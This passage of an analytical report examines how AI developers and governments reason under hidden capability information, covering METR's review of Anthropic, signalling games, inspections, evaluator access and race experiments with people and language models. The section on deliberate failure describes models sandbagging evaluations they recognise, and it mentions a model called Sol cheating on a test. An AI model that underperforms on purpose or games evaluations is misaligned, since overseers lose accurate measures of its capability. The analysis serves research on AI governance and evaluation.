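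METR judges the speed-up to be between 1.3 and 3 times, a wider range than the statistical interval. Infobae explains that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot narrow the range themselves. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check but feared giving other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

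Full access would not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A spy who stole the same files would also have trouble interpreting them. Even a fixed threshold can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

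A laboratory with hidden models has private information about its capability, but its rivals know that it can do at least what its released models can do. The uncertainty above that minimum grows with the delay before release and the pace of hidden work, so a rival has to estimate both.

### Deliberate failure and secret projects

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, either because its developer wants it to look weak or because training has given the model a reason to. Suppose its true 50 per cent horizon is 12 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of that. If it deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it could complete, regardless of their length, its measured 50 per cent horizon falls to about 5.4 hours. If horizons double every four months, the model looks almost five months less advanced than it is. More test runs would not correct this error, because they would only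 narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

Sol's cheating would have raised its score, so it is not an example of deliberate failure. But METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and a model would need to recognise a test to fail it selectively. A developer that told its model to fail would still know its own capability, as in the private condition. If the model failed deliberately without being told to, the developer could be wrong about its own position too, which is closer to the condition in which nobody knows anything.

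Secret projects are even harder to account for, because outsiders have no system to test. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), they conclude that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on.

If the government whose analysts report that the rival lags by 2 months also sees a 5 per cent chance that the rival has a secret project 6 months ahead of its visible one, its estimates change. The chance that the rival is ahead is then 6 per cent instead of 1.1 after the accurate report, and 11 per cent instead of 7.9 after the vague one. Even a perfectly accurate report of a 2-month lag could not bring the chance below 5 per cent, because better measurement of the visible project provides no evidence about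 the hidden one.

The static models leave out the possibility of a secret project. Even when players don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they know who is competing and the range from which each capability is drawn. A government that suspects a secret project is unsure of both, so it may not know how far behind it could be.

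## What a developer can credibly reveal

A government that suspects its rival of running a secret project would learn very little by asking, because the rival would deny it whether or not it was true. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because making them does not itself lower the speaker's payoff.

Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. Two laboratories that both want to stop on the same day can believe each other about the date. More often, though, a competitor has a reason to lie. A developer that fears sabotage wants to seem weak, one raising money wants to seem strong, and nearly all want to seem safe and well-meaning.

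### Claims that are expensive to fake

An action is more convincing than a statement if it is worthwhile for an honest developer but not for a dishonest one. Such an action is called a costly signal. Suppose any developer gains 5 if others believe its systems are safe. A careful developer that lets outsiders search its records loses 2 in time, while a careless one loses 10 because of what they will find. Only the careful developer would let them in, so outsiders can believe that it is careful. A donation to safety research would not distinguish the two developers, because both would give 2 and neither would give 10.

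The same reasoning applies to pace. A developer that claims to have paused training could lend its idle chips to someone else, which is a small sacrifice if the pause is real but a large one if the developer is secretly racing.

Capability is often easy to prove. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, describes how Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria in 1887 to improve his bargaining position. An AI developer could let a rival's experts test its model on new problems. Solving them would prove that the model is at least that capable, but failing would not prove that it isn't, because the model or its developer might be holding back. This limitation is serious because the claims that would reassure a rival are mostly negative, such as that a developer is not ahead, is not racing and has no secret project.

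### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose developers have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each can prove its own score at no cost. If outsiders assume a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only a developer scoring 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Developers publish even if no law requires it, because outsiders infer a low score from silence.

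The argument fails if disclosure harms the developer. If the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, developers that score below 20 stay silent. Outsiders then estimate a silent developer's score at 10. A developer scoring 20 would also be left with 10 after publishing, so it does equally well either way.

It also fails if outsiders aren't sure that a developer has a score to publish. If half of all developers have never run the test, those that score below about 41 can stay silent and pass for untested. About 29 per cent of silent developers are concealing a poor result, and outsiders cannot tell which. Requiring every developer to run the test could therefore bring out much of the hidden information, even if publication stayed voluntary.

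Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. They roughly agree about safety, but a high capability score that pleases investors may alarm a foreign government, so silence about capability is ambiguous. A laboratory also cannot publish a proof of safety if experts disagree about what the evidence means, as METR's researchers found when they reviewed Anthropic's internal data.

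### A state that wants to show restraint

Intentions are the hardest of the hidden facts to prove. Patell and Guest model a state A that expects to gain a decisive advantage from AI and a state B that fears A will use it to threaten B's survival. The game has four steps:

1. A is either restrained or aggressive. A knows which, but B knows only the probability of each.
2. A chooses how large a signal of restraint to send, if any.
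3. B sees the signal and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits.
4. If B has waited, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

In the main version, the signal is a promise that costs A an amount m if A breaks it. The payoffs are these:

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c |
| A uses its advantage | V − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −L |
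| A holds back | 0 | 0 |

Here c is the cost of war, V is what an aggressive A gains from dominance, and L is B's loss, which is larger than c. If c = 20, V = 50 and L = 100, then without a signal B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that A is aggressive.

If A would lose at least 50 by breaking the promise, even an aggressive A will keep it, so B can safely wait without knowing A's intentions. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types of A behave alike, so B learns nothing about which type it faces.

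In a separating equilibrium, only a restrained A would make the promise. This cannot happen with the payoffs above, because an aggressive A would face an attack and lose 20 if it made no promise, but would lose nothing if it made the same promise.

Patell and Guest then suppose that an aggressive A loses an amount r if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears B will catch up. Separation becomes possible if r is at least 20 and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 70. An aggressive A would then rather fight at once. B learns A's type, but war occurs whenever A is aggressive, so a 30 per cent chance that A is aggressive means a 30 per cent chance of war. In the pooling equilibrium, B learns nothing about A's type and there is no war.

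### Four ways to pay for a signal

The result depends on when A pays the cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal:

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Can it make an aggressive A hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Yes, if the cost is at least V |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
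| Reducible cost | Now, but A recovers it by holding back | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the cost is at least V |

(The troops and the base are standard examples of showing a willingness to fight, not of showing restraint.)

A sunk cost fails as a signal of restraint because an aggressive A is more willing to bear it than a restrained A. Avoiding an attack is worth 20 to a restrained A, the amount it would lose in a war. It is worth 70 to an aggressive A, which also gains 50 from dominance. A sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore be far more than the restrained type would accept.

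Signals that do change A's later choice have to be very large. A reputation for keeping promises may be worth little to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore consider a deposit of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but if it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. However, a deposit that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a state with powerful AI, and that state might also be able to take the chips back by force.

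A's intentions may also change between its promise and its decision. According to Patell and Guest's formula, B waits only if the probability that a restrained A turns aggressive is at most c/L, which is 20 per cent here. They appear to be mistaken in presenting this as a threat to the pooling equilibrium, because an aggressive A in that equilibrium would already lose more by breaking its promise than it could gain. Their concern still makes sense if new leaders might want dominance more than anyone expected, since a penalty of 50 for breaking the promise would not restrain a government that valued dominance at 200.

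Vaynman argues in a book on arms control that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make rivals more willing to sign agreements. States that had relied on informal understandings may want a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while those that had expected deception may risk one with intensive verification.

### Making aggression harder

A could also try to make its own aggression impossible instead of giving itself more to lose from it. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, hardware that prevents AI systems from gaining certain capabilities, and AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. B would have to check that every system it knew about had these limits and that A had no other systems. A limited system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the limits, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

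Their nearer-term proposals are less ambitious. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. These measures would probably not be enough on their own, and some could cause alarm. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

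Small measures matter more if B is unsure about several things. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that A would then get it, and a 60 per cent chance that A would use it against B. The combined chance is 21.6 per cent, just above B's threshold for attacking. If diplomacy lowered the last figure to 50 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 18 per cent and B would wait. For this reason, Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible in realistic conditions than in the hardest case, where B is sure that A will gain the advantage.

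### Why rivals keep each other guessing

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show why states may create uncertainty rather than remove it, even if it is dangerous. The two states in their models start with no secrets, invest in military capacity and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested.

In an invented example, A and B bargain over something worth 10. B can secretly pay 1 to arm. War would destroy 2 of the 10 and leave B with 5 if it is armed or 2 if it isn't. A offers B either 5 or 2 without knowing whether B has armed.

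If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 5, so B could have got the same offer without paying to arm. If A were sure that B was unarmed, it would offer 2, and B would do better by arming. In equilibrium, B therefore arms 60 per cent of the time, and A makes the low offer a third of the time. An armed B rejects the low offer, so war breaks out in 20 per cent of cases.

A expects 5 and B expects 4. Both would do better if B agreed to stay unarmed in return for 4.5, which would leave A with 5.5. But B could take the 4.5 and arm anyway.

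### Inspections that reveal too much

A developer could support its claims by letting a rival inspect its work. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse arms inspections because visits that reveal whether a state is cheating may also show where its forces are weak, how to attack a base or whom to recruit as a spy.

In their model, B can try to arm in each period at a cost of k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. B keeps to a deal if

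δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The left side is what B risks by cheating. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and δ discounts next period's payoffs, as in Bas and Coe's model. The right side is what B hopes to gain. W is B's payoff if it succeeds in arming, and P is its payoff if A catches and punishes it.

Suppose the dispute is worth 10 in total and conflict now would give A 6 and B 2, so S = 2 and P = 2. With W = 7, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, A needs at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. But inspections also make conflict more attractive to A. Under Coe and Vaynman's second condition, if conflict becomes worth more than about 7.1 to A, no division of the gains will keep both sides in the deal.

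| Inspections | Chance of detection | Value of conflict to A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6 and 2 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Limited | 60% | 7 and 1.5 | A deal is possible |
| Intrusive | 90% | 7.5 and 1.2 | No deal, because A would exploit what it learned |

If inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Because they also reveal other information, sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured outsiders, which contributed to the war in 2003.

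A government that intends to cheat can also claim to fear spying as an excuse to keep inspectors out, so its stated fears are imperfect evidence of its real reasons. Iraq had no banned weapons left to hide, though it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

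### What an AI developer would expose

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst for small activities that are easy to disguise and take place alongside other secrets. For AI, this makes some facts much easier to share than others:

| What a developer reveals | Hidden fact it helps to show | What else it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute use | Pace, and whether a large secret project exists | Budget, research plans and sites to sabotage |
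| Tests of released models | The minimum level of its capability | Very little |
| Internal models | Current capability, pace and some evidence of safety | Training methods, and possibly the models themselves |
| Safety failures | Safety state | Weaknesses that attackers could use, and grounds for lawsuits |

Data centres are large and hard to disguise, so compute is probably the closest equivalent to warships in a naval arms race. But compute figures could understate the capability of a developer with more efficient algorithms, as DeepSeek's progress suggested. Access to internal models would reveal more about capability and safety, but that evidence is hard to separate from the methods a competitor would most like to copy.

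A treasure-hunt example in Mattsson, Berker and colleagues' *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates what a developer can lose by revealing what it knows. Two players each search one of two places, and they split the treasure if they choose the same one. A player who alone knows the location expects three-quarters of the treasure, but if both know, each expects half. A laboratory that revealed which research route worked would give up a similar advantage.

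A developer that expects to be punished for every safety failure it reports has a reason not to look for failures. If it then reports none, outsiders cannot tell whether it found none or never checked.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

A trusted third party can report a conclusion without passing on the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for working with evaluators. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, including information about compute and training.

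In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can therefore learn about Anthropic's internal capabilities, pace and safety, but the public and Anthropic's rivals see only the findings METR publishes.

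Anthropic cannot veto those findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This partly restores the logic of unravelling, because readers know that Anthropic is withholding something. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

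The evaluators' independence is a weaker point. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and both companies choose their own evaluators. To accept their findings, the Chinese government would have to trust an American nonprofit that an American company had picked. Even a fully trusted evaluator inside one laboratory could not rule out a secret project elsewhere.

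Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and some risks depend on how a company monitors its systems. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but it is right that outsiders cannot judge a company's monitoring by testing its models alone.

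OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. The assessors should learn something about OpenAI's safety through these agreements, but probably less than METR can learn at Anthropic.

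### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to review the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

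The companies have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then.

The accord mainly concerns safety, and the audit reports go to each company's own board. A board that learned of a problem could slow its company down, but rivals would learn little unless someone published the results. Even then, a clean audit would reveal nothing about capability or intentions, and a company could pass one while racing at full speed.

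### Reporting failures to a rival or a government

The United States announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026. Each government could use it to report safety failures to the other. An admission of failure is easier to believe than a claim of safety, because a government rarely gains by inventing an embarrassing accident. But a government could still leave out its worst incidents, and its silence would not be evidence of safety unless the other government could detect some of them independently.

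The explanation would matter too, because the other side has reason to be cautious if the problem came from a flaw in a training method both sides use, but reason to hurry if it came from its rival's carelessness.

A channel also cannot transmit information that a developer hasn't yet discovered or passed on. OpenAI's incident involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, gives a rough measure of the delay. The incident happened in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government in September, two to four months after it happened.

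Those months include two delays. One to three months passed before OpenAI knew, and up to two more passed before it told the government. A strict reporting deadline could shorten only the second delay. Shortening the first would require better monitoring inside the company.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, and a developer that took months to notice what its own agents had done could not have warned a rival before then. However, one incident cannot show how long such delays usually are, and hiding a failure is different from hiding a change of pace.

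## How people and language models behave in simulated races

The models described so far assume that competitors work out their best choice from what they know. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by running small races with volunteers and language models, and by having people play governments and companies in larger simulated races.

### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a study that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran online between June 2024 and July 2025. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company racing against one other person's.

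In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points, whatever the rival did:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

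The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent cap, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk. The loser faced no such risk, and the winner's setback did not harm the loser.

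Players could see their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so information was always public. The race resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race at full enmity, because a lead of half a step won the whole prize and the loser was left with very little.

The cap should have mattered a great deal. Domingos and Han's formulas give these average earnings for players who never change their choice:

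| Risk cap | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

Two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones when the cap is 10 per cent, but much worse at the higher caps. Even then, a player who expects a reckless rival earns more by being reckless too.

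People responded much less than these numbers suggest. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent cap and 56 per cent of the time at both the 60 and 90 per cent caps. Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, but the data did not support it. They added the 10 per cent cap later. Its effect is uncertain because they recruited the groups at different times, and 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for players' backgrounds. Players' attitudes to risk, which Domingos and Han measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

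Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. When earnings strongly influence copying, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at the two lower caps and almost none at 90 per cent. To fit the real data, they had to make that influence very weak. In the fitted model, a player has only a 62 per cent chance of adopting a strategy that earns 50 points more.

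The small prize of £2 may explain some of this noise, since a player could choose Unsafe out of curiosity and lose little. The head of an AI company would have far more to lose and to gain, so it isn't clear whether real stakes would make people more or less careful.

### What players responded to

In the main analysis, the rival's last choice was the best predictor of what a player did next. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time.

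Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis gives a weaker result. It allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, and the odds then rise by only a third, which is not quite statistically significant. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs, though early copying could have created some of those differences.

The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first choice of the race. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Domingos and Han did not preregister any of these tests.

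They suggest that fear of falling behind drives players to take risks. But the payoffs also reward a player who is behind for choosing Unsafe, whether or not that player is afraid. Unsafe always earns 1.4 points more per round, and a player that finishes behind cannot suffer a setback. A player with no hope of catching up should therefore choose Unsafe every time. In a real race, a company in that position could still be harmed by its own unsafe systems.

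### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same game, with the same payoff table, prize of 100 and hidden end. Each model played against a copy of itself. Domingos and Han also worked on this study.

The next table compares the language models with the human players. For the last column, Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each group's choices and measured how much that model's predictions relied on each piece of information.

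| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Most useful information for predicting the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress (44% of the total weight) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk cap, in effect |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Risk cap (35%) |
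| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last choice (34%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk cap (40%) |

For people, the gap in progress had 14 per cent of the weight in the predictions and the risk cap had 12 per cent, so position mattered about as little as the stated risk. Even with all the information, the predictions were only slightly better than guesses.

Some models matched people in one respect but not another. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did but hardly responded to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival's last choice much as people did but chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

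People's play varied far more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns, and the human players showed all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's play fell into two patterns, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the 10 per cent cap and almost never at 90 per cent. According to the earnings table, these are the better choices when two players are certain to act alike, and two copies of the same model are nearly certain to do so. Rival laboratories would use different models, so the restraint seen at 90 per cent might not carry over to a race between them.

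The instructions affected the models' choices even more than the risk cap did. Pham and colleagues had each model play an executive and described the executive's appetite for risk at one of six levels. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a government rehearsed a race with AI players, its descriptions of the other side could therefore determine the result.

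It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven newer models may do much better, but the study doesn't establish this.

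### Secrecy and theft in Intelligence Rising

Players in both of these races have nothing to hide from each other, but secrecy was central to the role-playing game Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 sessions of the game between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually had 8 to 12 participants in four teams, two playing the United States and China and two playing technology companies. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

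In each turn, every team chose its policies and research projects before learning the others' choices. A team could keep either kind of choice secret, in which case the game's facilitator worked out the result in private.

In most games, teams broke rules in private while criticising others in public for doing the same. For example, a company might sign a treaty against advancing the most capable AI and then continue the research in secret. A few games included an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator privately asked each side whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not.

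Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in hacking. A theft could then wipe out the research lead in a single turn, and teams that had neglected security realized their mistake too late. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up military power seemed to cause less instability than building up hacking ability, and suggest this may be because everyone could see the military build-up. They add that players seemed to regard hacking as a smaller breach of international norms, which could have made them more willing to use it.

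The companies almost always raced to advance as fast as they could, even when all research was public. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

These patterns come from the memories of three facilitators who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper gives few exact counts. The rules also influenced the results. The designers gave teams hacking powers and conditions for victory, facilitators judged how hard it would be to cheat on a treaty, and dice often settled whether the final AI system was safe. The games are good evidence that informed people think of theft and deception when the rules allow them, but weak evidence of how often real governments would choose them.

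### Whether a visible gap calmed the race

The static models predict that competitors who can see they are nearly level will cut safety, and that a wide gap will usually make the race safer. The most direct test would show the gap to some players and hide it from others, which none of these studies did:

| Study | What players knew about rivals | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Human race | Last choice, earnings, risk and progress | The risk cap |
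| Language-model races | The same | The risk cap, the model, the instructions and the number of players |
| Intelligence Rising | Open actions, and any secret ones they uncovered | Nothing systematically |

Players in the two race experiments all started level rather than in assigned positions, and a player got ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than its rival. A reckless leader may therefore be ahead because it was reckless from the start, which makes it hard to tell how being ahead affects a player's behavior.

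Domingos and Han's regressions also compare players who are ahead with players who are behind, whereas the prediction compares close races with distant ones. Suppose two players have just chosen Safe and would each have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next if they were level. If one is a step ahead, the estimated chances are 43 per cent for the leader and 57 per cent for the laggard. The average is still 50 per cent, so the gap makes the leader less reckless and the laggard more so, without reducing recklessness overall. That would make a race safer if only the winner's system could cause a disaster, but not if both systems were equally dangerous.

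Wide gaps between players were rare. After five rounds, two players could be at most 2.5 steps apart. A player who was then two steps behind needed at least four more rounds to catch up, and there was a 41 per cent chance that the race would last that long, so few players could be sure they had lost.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. This difference does not clearly show that being ahead makes the model more cautious, because Pham and colleagues counted players tied for first place as leaders, and in theory a tie and a comfortable lead have opposite effects. When the instructions described a bold executive, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63 per cent) than players in last place (50 per cent).

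In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the side in second place learned that its rival was about to finish and attacked to stop it. The models of preventive attack fit this result better than the static models, which cannot produce it because a laggard can respond only by changing its own safety level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that avoiding such attacks often required an earlier agreement that the winner would respect other states' independence.

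Researchers could test the prediction directly with a small change to Domingos and Han's experiment, giving randomly chosen players a head start and hiding the progress display from half the pairs. If players varied as much as they did in the original experiment, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take at least 350 players in each condition, slightly more than Domingos and Han analysed in total.
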